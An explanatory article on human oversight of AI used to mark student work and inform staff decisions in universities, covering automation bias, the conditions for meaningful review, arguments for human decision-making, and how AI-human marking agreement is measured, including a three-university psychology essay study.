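# Human Oversight of AI in Grading, Student Outcomes and Academic Staff Decisions

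## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI that evaluates students and staff?

Human oversight of AI in education means that a person stays responsible for the result when software helps evaluate a student or an employee. Machines have scored multiple-choice tests for decades. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, have extended machine scoring to essays, reports and job applications.

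For students, the decisions include marks, degree classes, admission to a course, extra support for those who seem likely to drop out, and findings of cheating. Universities also use AI when they hire staff, appraise them and consider them for promotion, and university leaders use forecasts and rankings to decide which courses to open or close. Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A lecturer can correct the mark on a practice essay the next day, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns of the mistake.

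The usual safeguard is that a person makes or approves the final decision. Meaningful human oversight also requires that person to have the information, competence, time and authority to change the decision before it takes effect, and to use them.

### How software arrives at a mark or a score

To mark an essay with an LLM, a lecturer or a software company writes a prompt containing the assignment question, the rubric (the marking criteria, with a description of the work that earns each band of marks) and an instruction to return a mark with comments, then adds the student's essay. The model converts the text into numbers, calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, adds one, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It doesn't have to count points to produce a mark, although a designer can ask for a mark on each criterion and have an ordinary program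 add them up. Changing the wording of the prompt can change the mark, so researchers test different versions. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a study in which two versions of ChatGPT graded 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria under four different prompts. The model generates its comments by the same process as the mark, so a reader cannot treat them as a record of how it reached that mark. *AI-Assisted Grading in Higher Education* (Flores, Cline and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a Californian university's AI ethics board, points out that nobody can yet say precisely how a modern AI system assesses student work.

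A predictive score is based on past records. Suppose a university wants to know which first-year students may leave. Its analysts collect what the university knew about earlier students by week six, such as attendance and failed assignments, and whether each student later left. A statistical method then gives each fact a weight, choosing the weights that best separate students who left from those who stayed. In logistic regression, a common method, the probability of leaving is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a starting value plus the weights that apply to the student. With an invented starting value of −2, and weights of 0.8 for poor attendance and 0.6 for a failed assignment, a student with both has a z of −0.6 and a probability of about 0.35. Someone at the university must also choose the cut-off, perhaps 0.3, above which a student appears on an adviser's screen as "at risk". If the model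 is well calibrated, about 35 in every 100 students with that score leave. The adviser still has to ask this student why they stopped attending.

Software that ranks job applicants can use the same method, with past hires in place of past students. Detectors of AI-written text also output a score. *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that these detectors rely on features such as word frequency and sentence structure, and cannot trace how a student composed the text.

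### What the machine does and what is left for the person

In marking, the machine's share of the work can be small or complete.

| Role of the machine | What it does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Compares marks that people have already given and flags the odd ones | The whole judgement, then a second look at the flagged work |
| Drafter | Turns a marker's notes into feedback, or suggests wording | The mark, and making sure the comments are true of this essay |
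| Primary marker | Sets a mark first, usually with feedback | Reviewing some or all of the results, and accepting, editing or rejecting them |
| Sole marker | Sets the mark with no human judgement | Choosing and testing the system beforehand, and hearing appeals afterwards |

Sole marking is long established where each question has one right answer. Jisc, the British agency for digital technology in colleges and universities, reports in *Staff perceptions of AI 2025* (2025) that staff use AI to mark binary answers, draft feedback and check alignment with the grading criteria. Some are also trying it on whole assignments.

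An AI asked only to draft feedback can easily become the primary marker without the lecturer noticing. A lecturer who decides on a mark and then asks for help with the wording has already made the judgement. But if the lecturer asks for draft comments first, a phrase such as "sound but largely descriptive" suggests a band of marks before the lecturer has chosen one.

The role of software in hiring also varies. It may check that applications are complete, summarise them or rank them for a panel. It may also reject the lowest-ranked applications before anyone on the panel opens them, so the panel never assesses those applicants.

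### One essay, two lecturers

Two lecturers mark the same 2,000-word second-year history essay. The first reads it with the rubric beside her. The argument appears only on the third page, which counts against it, but the student has found a local newspaper that nobody else in the class used. She wavers between 62 and 65, looks back at an essay she marked that morning, and settles on 62. The second lecturer opens the essay on a marking platform that already shows a mark of 62 and a page of AI feedback: clear structure, good range of sources, limited critical analysis. He scrolls through the essay, sees nothing that contradicts the feedback, and clicks approve.

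A student can receive a 62 under a lecturer's name whether the lecturer read the work or simply approved the AI's assessment. If the student asks why the mark was not 65, a lecturer who read the work can answer from her own reading, while one who did not can only repeat the AI's assessment.

The first lecturer is a decision-maker, someone who examines the case and forms their own judgement. She would still be one if she had used software to check a date or tidy her comments. The second is a supported reviewer, someone who starts from an AI's proposed decision and accepts, edits or rejects it. In England and Wales the difference could matter when a student complains, because the independent adjudicator for student complaints cannot rule on academic judgement. According to *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), a commentary on the British higher education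 site Wonkhe, the protection this restriction gives universities assumes that an expert looked at the work and formed a view. Data protection law has a related concept, the solely automated decision, which is one made without meaningful human involvement, even if a person is nominally part of the process.

A reviewer with AI support can still provide meaningful oversight. If the second lecturer had read the essay properly, he might have noticed the newspaper and raised the mark, or weighed everything and agreed with 62. Instead, he showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. He would probably also have missed a false criticism in the AI feedback, such as that the essay ignored a leading historian, because he was not looking for errors.

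Anchoring happens when a number someone has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it, and it can affect careful readers too. A lecturer who would have given an essay 68 unaided may see a mark of 62, reread the essay closely and settle on 64, confident that the mark is her own. Wonkhe, describing ordinary office life, writes that once a number is there, "disagreeing with it becomes work". Experiments can measure how far teachers give way in practice.

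De-skilling, which takes longer to appear, happens when people lose a skill or never acquire it because a machine does the work they would have practised on. If the second lecturer marked by hand for ten years before the platform arrived, he can probably go back to it. A colleague who starts next year and only ever approves marks may never learn what separates a 62 from a 68. Wheeler's essay describes educators becoming overseers of systems and warns that universities may come to devalue slow, interpretive work, though this is an argument rather than a measured finding.

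### What oversight needs, and how it fails behind a signature

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for a person supervising an AI system to reduce the risks it creates: the power to change something that matters, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. For a lecturer or a hiring panel, these translate into the five practical requirements in the definition of meaningful oversight, any of which can be missing even when someone has signed the decision.

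A person reviewing an AI's mark needs the essay, the rubric and some idea of what went into the software. A platform that displays the mark but keeps the essay two clicks away makes it easy to approve the mark without reading the essay. If the software dropped the student's charts when it converted the file, a reviewer who does not know this may agree that the essay lacks evidence. An adviser who sees a red "at risk" label without the attendance record behind it has just as little basis for disagreeing.

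A competent overseer understands both the subject and the tool. Sterz and colleagues give the example of physicians, who are better able to recognise a system's wrong diagnosis if they know the disease well. A part-time tutor can sign off AI marks for a module they have never taught, but they may lack the subject knowledge to recognise a wrong mark. Training helps, particularly when it shows people examples of the system's mistakes before they have to catch real ones.

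Of the things a reviewer needs, time is the easiest to calculate. At 20 minutes each, 120 essays of 2,000 words take 40 hours to mark. If a department brings in AI marking and allows five hours for review, the reviewer has two and a half minutes per essay, and few people can read 2,000 words that quickly. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, said in a January 2026 working paper quoted by Wonkhe that there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response. That may be too strong for university essays, because writing comments takes a good part of the marking time and software could shorten that work without reducing the time spent reading. But if a department saves time by having reviewers read less, it weakens the oversight.

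A reviewer with authority can change the result before it takes effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference. A lecturer has a pseudo-option if the platform releases marks at noon and accepts corrections from one o'clock, or if the exams office sends back every mark that differs from the AI's by more than five points. Reviewers who doubt they can justify a change may also leave the AI's output alone if overriding it requires a report and approving it doesn't. For an AI tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the reviewer can overwrite or disregard the output and then report problems to the supplier.

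A person may have all of this and not use it. After seeing several hundred sensible marks, a person can rationally pay less attention to the next one, which can lead to a habit psychologists call "learned carelessness". Motives can also conflict. In a hiring example from Sterz and colleagues, a manager has to guard against unfairness in the AI's selection and invite only the best candidates, but the only remedy for the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

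Outsiders cannot easily tell whether reviewers are checking the AI's marks. If reviewers change 1% of marks, that could mean that the software is very good or that nobody is checking. To find out, a university would need people who have not seen the AI's marks to grade a sample of the same work.

The Centre for AI in Education's *Universities Tell Students How to Use AI* (2025), from Loughborough University, argues that human oversight requires the right person to have authority at the right decision point. A dean who approves a module's average mark is a human in the process, but cannot correct an individual student's grade by approving the average.

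### How many staff use AI, and for what

EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, surveyed 1,960 university staff with three partner associations between 29 September and 13 October 2025. In the resulting report, *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education* (January 2026), 94% said they had used AI tools for work in the previous six months, but only 54% knew of any policy or guideline on such use. The sample leans heavily towards administration and the United States. Only 12% were faculty, and about 89% of those who gave a location worked at American institutions. In hiring, 32% had used AI to write job descriptions and 6% to screen applications. The survey's list of 30 tasks did not include marking.

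CUPA-HR, a human resources association and one of the partners, analysed the answers of the 349 respondents who work in HR. *AI Adoption and Attitudes in Higher Ed HR* (Julie Burrell and Jacqueline Bichsel, March 2026) reports that most of them knew of no policy on using AI for work, although they handle sensitive records about colleagues and applicants.

Faculty in North America are less likely than those elsewhere to use AI in teaching. Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), whose respondents in 35 countries included 18,114 faculty, found that 77% of faculty use AI in teaching, up from 61% in 2025. In the United States and Canada, the share is 54%.

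Far fewer say they mark with AI. Elon University and AAC&U's *The AI Challenge* (2026), which surveyed a non-scientific sample of 1,057 American faculty between 29 October and 26 November 2025, found that 11% had used generative AI to grade student work, most of them only a little, and 19% had used it to give feedback. *How UBC Faculty Are Using Generative AI* reports a survey that the University of British Columbia ran between 17 February and 9 March 2026. Of the 288 faculty who used AI for teaching, 7%, or about 20 people, said they graded with it. The figures for British schools are similar. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* describes a YouGov poll of 1,033 people in which 8% of teachers said they mark with AI, and *State of education*, a 2026 survey by the teaching union NEU, found 7%.

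The true figures for marking may be higher, because all of these are self-reported. In the Elon University and AAC&U survey, 71% of faculty regard grading essays with AI as cheating, which gives their colleagues a reason not to disclose it. Some staff may also use AI without knowing it. One respondent told EDUCAUSE that AI is now built into the school's software packages, so it is hard to tell when a suggestion comes from AI. Flores and colleagues report that grading features are appearing in the learning platforms that universities already use.

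University rules on AI in marking have not kept up with its use. The Centre for AI in Education analysed the public guidance that 16 British universities give their staff. One university effectively kept AI out of marking and feedback, and four allowed some use under conditions such as human review. Eight offered principles for designing assessments but no detailed rules on marking, and three were silent or ambiguous.

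## Why should a person make these decisions?

If a university requires a person to approve every AI mark only because AI makes mistakes, it should drop the rule once a machine marks more accurately than its lecturers. This may happen before long. OpRaise, a research project led from the University of Cambridge, tested three AI systems on psychology essays from three British universities. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, concludes that none of the systems is good enough yet, but that the technology could reach the desired level soon.

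People who want a human to make these decisions usually give one or more of four reasons: a person can consider context, can answer for the decision, can show students that someone has read their work, and has the professional authority to judge it. If a machine were accurate enough, most of the argument from context and part of the argument from professional authority would no longer hold. The arguments from accountability and recognition would still hold, because they don't depend on the machine being wrong.

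### Context that the rubric leaves out

1. A fair decision takes account of everything relevant to the case.
2. Rubrics and databases leave out some of what is relevant.
3. A person can notice and weigh what they leave out, and a machine cannot.
4. Therefore a person should decide.

*Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (2026) compares an AI's marks for student programs with those of human graders. The AI's average mark was 60 and the humans' was 81, and the two sets of marks had no statistically significant correlation (−0.18). The paper attributes this partly to the AI's inability to consider effort, improvement over time or exceptional circumstances. The disagreement could also mean that the AI judged the code badly or that the humans were generous, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026), in which 27 students compared AI and human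 grading, reports student complaints that the AI overlooked effort and their progress through the course.

Whether effort should affect a mark at all is debatable. Many universities hide students' names from exam markers so that knowledge of a student cannot influence the result. By contrast, the philosopher Joshua Schulz suggests in *Machine Grading and Moral Learning* (The New Atlantis, 2014) that a professor can give a clever but lazy student a lower grade than the work strictly merits, and a struggling but passionate student a higher one. This might motivate both students on a practice essay, but on an essay that counts towards a degree, it would be unfair to a classmate who handed in equally good work.

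Context within the work is a better example. The rubric didn't cover the history student's discovery of a local newspaper, but the lecturer could see its value because she knew which sources the rest of the class had used. A more capable AI might see it too if it had the other students' essays.

The argument for a human decision is strongest when the decision concerns a person rather than a piece of work. Tussyadiah (2026) writes in *Should managers use AI to judge employees?* that decisions about promotion, redundancy or dismissal require managers to understand context, recognise potential and consider exceptional circumstances. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes considering three things before applying a general rule to someone: how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. An adviser who talks to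 a student scored as "at risk" may learn that the student's absences began when a parent fell ill, which the score could not show.

However, software can also ask questions, and a future system might weigh the answers better than a busy adviser. The need for context is a reason to give the decision to whoever or whatever understands the whole case best. For now that is often a person, but it may not always be.

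### Answering for the decision

1. Anyone whose studies or job depend on a decision should be able to get reasons for it from someone who must defend it or put it right.
2. A machine cannot take on that duty, because it loses nothing if the decision was careless.
3. A person can answer for a decision only if they understood it and could have changed it.
4. Therefore a person with that understanding and power should make the decision, or control it.

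*Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a paper about software development, summarises a widely used definition by the scholar Mark Bovens. Accountability is a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. For a lecturer, the forum might be an exam board or an appeal panel. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) points out that marking is an exercise of public authority in many countries. Lecturers there have a heavier duty to explain and justify their marking.

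We would still need a person to make these decisions even if AI systems became more accurate. A student with the right mark can still ask why it is not higher. And if a system marks 99 out of 100 students correctly, the other student needs someone who can look at the work and correct the mark.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers several arguments for a general right to a human decision: that humans decide more accurately, that people need a human in order to take part and put their reasons, that machines fail to treat cases individually or to reason about them, and that machine decisions harm society more widely. He finds that none of these justifies such a right. People also design the machines, so in his view the dispute is about when a person is involved. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protections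 for privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports him, arguing that people should insist on better decisions whether they come from humans or machines. Writing in Psyche, Huq adds that appeals to a human can increase errors. If the parents who challenge correct low grades are mostly wealthy, and reviewers give way, the results become less accurate and less fair.

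A lecturer who is asked about a mark can reread the essay, concede a point and change the mark in her own name. Huq is right that a human appeal can make a good result worse, and the lecturer may make her reasons sound neater afterwards than they were. A university could also answer for its software much as it does for its exam papers, by testing it, publishing the results and compensating students when it fails. But a student who asked about one mark would then hear mainly about the system's average performance. The AI's comments would not explain that mark, since they are not a record of how the AI reached it.

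Huq also sets limits on the use of machines. He would not use them to judge things that cannot be measured well, such as employees' performance in jobs where no good measure of it exists, or to make ethical or morally charged judgements. His article concerns decisions by American government bodies, but both limits apply readily to universities, where much of an academic's contribution is hard to measure and choosing whom to make redundant is partly a moral decision.

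To be accountable for a mark, a person must know the work well enough to defend the mark and have the power to change it. Accountability alone doesn't require a person to mark every essay.

### Being read by someone

1. Assessment is part of a relationship, in which a student offers work and a teacher takes it seriously.
2. Students value that attention for its own sake, and it makes them more willing to act on the comments.
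3. A machine cannot give it, however good its comments are.
4. Therefore a person should read students' work and respond to it.

In *Why We Still Need Teachers*, a post for the Australasian higher education research society HERDSA, Thomas Corbin, Gene Flenady and Joanna Tai argue that an AI cannot recognise a student's effort because it cannot make an effort or be vulnerable itself. They define recognition as people's mutual acknowledgement of each other's agency, vulnerability and shared humanity. They accept that AI can give useful "extra-recognitive" feedback, such as immediate corrections and technical help.

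OpRaise held nine focus groups of about an hour each, with a total of 14 staff and 11 students, and showed them feedback written by people and by LLMs. It describes an implicit "social contract" between academics and students, based on shared expectations of respect, learning, fairness and mutual support. Participants agreed unanimously that interaction between staff and students is a key value in education. Some students would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. A student at Manchester Metropolitan University said that terrible AI feedback on an essay someone had worked hard on might make it feel as if the work "hasn't been received by anyone of importance". Academics could lose out too, because reading students' work shows them what students have understood and helps them plan their teaching.

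Some participants thought AI might solve the problem of subjectivity in human marking, but many welcomed that subjectivity as fair and important. Staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs, and trust between staff, students and institutions was already low. Some people may therefore oppose AI marking because they distrust those who would introduce it.

A study of this size can show which reasons people give, including some that a questionnaire might have left out, but not how common those reasons are. If, for example, five of 11 randomly chosen students said they would feel cheated, the share among all students could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 77%, even before accounting for how people influence one another in a group discussion. The report gives no count and refers only to "some student participants", whereas a member of the team describes them as "many students" in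 the University of Cambridge's press release, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*. The study also covered only psychology, where essays matter more than they would in engineering, say.

The Center for Engaged Learning (2026), summarising a review of studies, also reports that students tend to trust feedback labelled as human more than feedback labelled as AI. But the OpRaise participants struggled to tell the two apart when the comments had no label. Students still lose something when they cannot tell the difference, because a student who is pleased with a lecturer's comments is partly pleased that the lecturer read the essay. If the student later learns that the lecturer did not read it, better comments will not make up for that. The recognition argument would therefore still hold if the machine were more accurate.

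The same argument can be used to criticise universities that already mark by hand. *Currently reading Corbin et al. (2026)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes later work in which the same three researchers count generic comments as a failure of recognition and object to universities outsourcing marking to temporary staff who do not teach the students. Students who get back only a number on an anonymous exam also receive little recognition, and the lecturer who scrolled through an essay and clicked approve gave none. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* suggests that if AI took over routine grading, teachers could spend more time on mentoring, which might give students more personal attention than they get now. That depends on universities using the saved hours for mentoring instead of larger classes.

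### Professional authority

1. A mark certifies that a piece of work meets the standards of a discipline.
2. People trained in the discipline set those standards and interpret them.
3. Therefore those people should award the mark.

The University and College Union (UCU), which represents academic and other staff in British universities and colleges, sets out ten principles in *Principles for use of artificial intelligence* (March 2026). The union opposes using AI to automate grading, assessment design or feedback in a way that diminishes educators' professional role or undermines trust in decisions. It says AI should "enhance professional judgement, not replace or diminish it", and that no decision affecting students or staff should go ahead without meaningful human oversight and accountability. It is stricter about employment, saying employers must never use AI to make hiring decisions,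 deskill academic roles or enable intrusive surveillance. It also wants employers to reach agreement with unions before they introduce AI.

This wording allows AI to assist with marking but does not define meaningful oversight. A university and its union branch could therefore both endorse the principles and still disagree about whether five hours is enough to review 120 essays. UCU has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its arguments should still be judged on their merits.

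Some defenders of professional authority hold that a machine cannot judge work at all. A 2013 campaign against machine scoring argued that machines cannot read (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013). Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* (January 2026) similarly describes LLMs as lacking true semantic understanding and the capacity for human-like judgement. But if a system could pick out the newspaper and explain its value as well as a historian could, its lack of understanding would not make the mark less accurate, and would matter mainly to a student who wanted someone to understand the essay.

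Whether a person should make these decisions depends partly on where academics' authority comes from. If they have it because they judge work more accurately than anyone else, a more accurate machine would have the stronger claim. But accuracy cannot settle the matter if their authority comes from a discipline governing its own standards. OpRaise measured the accuracy of AI marks by comparing them with experts' marks, because universities accept academic judgement as the standard. A machine can learn to match that standard, but people still have to set it and revise it when, for example, historians start to value sources they used to ignore. Lecturers who rarely mark may also lose the skill.

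This supports academics' control over the criteria, checks on samples of marks, and disputed cases. OpRaise's advisory board went further, agreeing that human markers must keep final authority over marks, however much AI a university uses.

### The case for relying on machines

AI should be compared with real human markers, who are not always fair, expert or well rested. *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (Schwartz, 2025) describes Heather Van Otterloo, an American teacher of English who feels "grading fatigue" about halfway through a stack of essays. She may then skip a comment that she would have written 17 papers earlier, or mark a little more leniently.

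The e-Assessment Association, a digital assessment body whose members include exam boards and technology providers, argues that AI should be compared with human marking. Its *Assessment errors are nothing new* reports that schools and candidates in England challenged 4.6% of GCSE, AS and A-level grades in summer 2025. Reviews changed 72,880 grades, about a quarter of those challenged and 1.1% of all grades awarded. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that double marking and moderation exist because human markers tire, drift in their standards and disagree. The association would keep human oversight, but wants regulators to ask whether AI can make assessment more accurate, consistent and fair.

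This comparison is fair as a test of accuracy, and anyone who rejects AI marking because of its errors should count human errors too. But human and AI errors follow different patterns. A tired lecturer makes mistakes on some scripts and not others, and a second marker with different habits may catch them. If an AI overvalues long words, it does so for every student who uses them. A second AI may not help much, because the three systems that OpRaise tested agreed with one another more than with human markers. The exam figures also partly support human accountability, since those 72,880 corrections happened because someone could question a grade and a reviewer could change it.

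Human markers may also be biased. Tussyadiah accepts that AI can reduce some forms of human bias in managing staff, and a system that never sees a student's name cannot react to it. But humans can also mark anonymously, and an AI can learn biases from the human decisions used to train it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the argument that, because humans are flawed, machines will be an improvement. They say it overlooks the emotional and moral considerations involved in making decisions about people.

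Not all students want a human marker. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), students preferred immediate feedback from an automatic grader to delayed feedback from a person, although they were less keen to have it grade their exams. The question doesn't show whether they liked the machine or the speed. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), students on a programming course leaned towards AI-assisted grading, but only seven answered the survey. But in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), 43 of 49 students whose course had used an AI grading tool opposed its continued use. The students liked its speed and detailed feedback, but none thought it better than human evaluation. Students seem happiest with AI when they want quick help and little depends on the result.

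Sarpong (2026), who teaches finance at the University of the Free State in South Africa, argues in *AI no substitute for human judgement?* that AI would make human marking better. Sarpong writes that an examiner with 100 postgraduate scripts starts to rely on mental shortcuts by about the 40th, so the 40th student is bound to get worse feedback than the fifth. The external examiner of a finance thesis may also skim a chapter that uses an unfamiliar statistical technique, for lack of the dozens of hours needed to learn it. Sarpong would therefore have AI check calculations, compare answers with the rubric and propose a baseline score. The academic would become a "high-level editor and adjudicator" who reviews the AI's critiques, spot-checks difficult passages and refines the feedback. Sarpong doesn't expect this to save much time, but does expect more consistent and rigorous marking.

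Sarpong's argument about fatigue is convincing, though the article offers no measurements of it. The proposed remedy is less convincing. The article cites AI's success in medical, legal and finance exams, which shows that AI can answer hard questions but not that it can judge other people's answers. It also calls LLMs "flawless" at comparing facts with a rubric, but the study covered by Times Higher Education concluded that universities cannot rely on them for an accurate indication of a student's performance. Editing 100 AI critiques is tiring too, and an examiner who never learned a statistical technique is no better able to check the AI's account of it than the student's. If the academic marked first and the AI then looked for arithmetical errors and inconsistencies, much of the benefit would remain and the AI's score could not anchor the academic's.

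### Blame without control

Making a named person answer for each decision can also go wrong if that person had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this happens in accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

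One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led operators to believe there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, yet early news reports mainly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to explanations that consider only those mistakes.

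Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose of the plane when he needed to lower it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this plane. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it handed over control as designed, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

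The same thing could happen in marking. Suppose a department gives a tutor too little time to check the AI's marks, and the software has dropped the charts from 30 of the essays. When students complain, the supplier can say that a qualified person approved every mark, and the university can point to its policy that staff must check them. The tutor takes the blame, although other people bought the software and set the time limit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a similar example from medicine, in which a nurse takes the blame for missing a chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) links moral crumple zones especially to rules that require a human in the loop but amount to rubber-stamping.

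Oversight in name only can therefore be worse than openly letting software decide, because it catches few errors and hides who could have prevented them. If a university admitted that software had set the marks, students would at least know to complain to the people who chose and tested it.

People do not always blame the person closest to a machine when something goes wrong. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the computer and its manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish explains that months of inquiries had already traced the fault before the accidents became widely known. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews experiments on self-driving vehicles, which also had mixed results. In one, people held humans less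 responsible as automation increased, but another found that people may still blame passengers who had no direct control.

People who oversee an AI may not feel responsible either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. An AI left each participant six, four, two or one of the possible actions to choose from. Participants with one action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. All of them could reject every action offered, but they rarely did, and it could not save the drone. The participants were volunteers in a simulation with no real consequences, and the study did not measure whether anyone else blamed them. But it suggests that a tutor who can do little except click approve may not feel responsible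 for the marks, even though students and managers will see the tutor's name on them.

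## How accurately does AI mark student work?

The more often an AI marks work wrongly, the more errors a human reviewer has to catch. Reviewers can check multiple-choice marks against an answer key, but essays don't have one, so researchers compare the AI's marks with the marks people gave the same work. They can measure agreement in several ways, and the same AI can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

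### How researchers measure agreement

In this invented example, a lecturer and an AI each mark five essays. British universities mark out of 100 and sort the results into bands: 70 and above is a First, 60 to 69 an upper second, 50 to 59 a lower second, 40 to 49 a Third, and below 40 a fail.

| Essay | Lecturer's mark | AI's mark | Difference | Same band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 68 | −7 | No |
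| B | 68 | 65 | −3 | Yes |
| C | 62 | 62 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 55 | 64 | +9 | No |
| E | 45 | 56 | +11 | No |

Exact agreement, the share of essays that get the same mark from both markers, is 20%. Band agreement, the share that land in the same band, is 40%. The average difference is 6 marks if plus and minus signs are ignored, and +2 if they are included. The +2 makes the AI look slightly generous, although it gave the best essay 7 marks fewer than the other marker did and the worst essay 11 more.

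Rank correlation measures how closely two markers agree on the order of the essays. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of essays and d is the difference between an essay's two positions. The result ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. The AI swaps only essays C and D, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

A marker can get the average mark right but still rank the essays in the wrong order. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 but receive 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average and spread of the marks are correct, but the best essay gets the lowest mark and the rank correlation is −1.

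Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes account of both order and distance. It corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements most:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the lecturer gave mark i and the AI gave mark j. Eᵢⱼ is the number we would expect if we randomly reassigned the AI's marks among the essays. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so a ten-mark gap counts 100 times as much as a one-mark gap. The squared differences in the table add up to 260. With randomly reassigned marks, they would add up to 638 on average, so the QWK is 1 − 260/638, or about 0.59. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse than chance.

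A supplier could truthfully advertise this AI's rank correlation of 0.9, even though it would put three of the five students in the wrong band. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), people who run automated scoring generally accept a QWK above 0.70 and regard one above 0.80 as strong. But professional guidelines that Ofqual summarises set no single threshold, because the right one depends on what the marks are for.

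### Why human marks are an imperfect standard

Human markers often disagree. In Estonia's school-leaving essay exam, two people mark each essay, and a third is called in if their marks differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third marker in 2024, and that 60% of the 96 appeals that year raised the score. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of British psychology degrees, which found correlations between first and second markers from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units.

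This disagreement limits how closely any machine's marks can match a lecturer's. Suppose the marks of two equally reliable lecturers correlate at 0.5 and their errors are unrelated. Under classical test theory, a machine that always gave the average mark of a large panel of such lecturers would correlate with either of them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.71 could therefore be the best possible for one exam and mediocre for another on which lecturers agree more. A machine can also agree with each lecturer more closely than the lecturers agree with each other without being a better judge than the panel, because its marks only have to be less erratic than one person's.

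Agreement with a lecturer's marks also doesn't establish that an AI's marks are valid, meaning that they reflect the knowledge and skill the course is supposed to assess. A program that only counted words would agree quite well with a lecturer on any module where stronger students wrote more. Once students found out, they would pad their essays and the agreement would fall sharply.

Ofqual separates four possible claims about an AI marker: that it predicts human marks, complements human judgement, replicates it, or improves on it. Agreement between AI and human marks alone supports only the first, because it doesn't show how the system produced its marks. It also doesn't show whether the AI's errors consistently affect the same kinds of student. The same caution applies to AI scores for academics' research.

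### Psychology essays at three universities

OpRaise is the most thorough test on real university essays. For the study, 125 students volunteered 761 psychology essays they had submitted for assessment between 2022 and 2025, on 50 modules at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. In March 2026, OpRaise had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark every essay, and compared the results with the official marks. Privacy rules and technical limits restricted the choice of models, so the study did not use Google's largest model.

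The team wrote 27 prompts by combining three choices, each with three options. They gave the model no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric. They told it nothing about how marks are usually distributed, described the usual distribution, or described it and warned against bunching marks in the middle. They asked it to give a mark directly, work through the criteria one by one, or choose a band and then a mark within it. The team then tested every combination on 153 essays and kept the prompt with the lowest error for each model. No model did best with the full rubric. Claude and Gemini did best with no rubric, and GPT-5.4 did best with the summary.

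A weighted average of the three models' marks gave these results:

| University | Same band | Average difference | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 marks | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 marks | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 marks | 0.33 | 0.36 |

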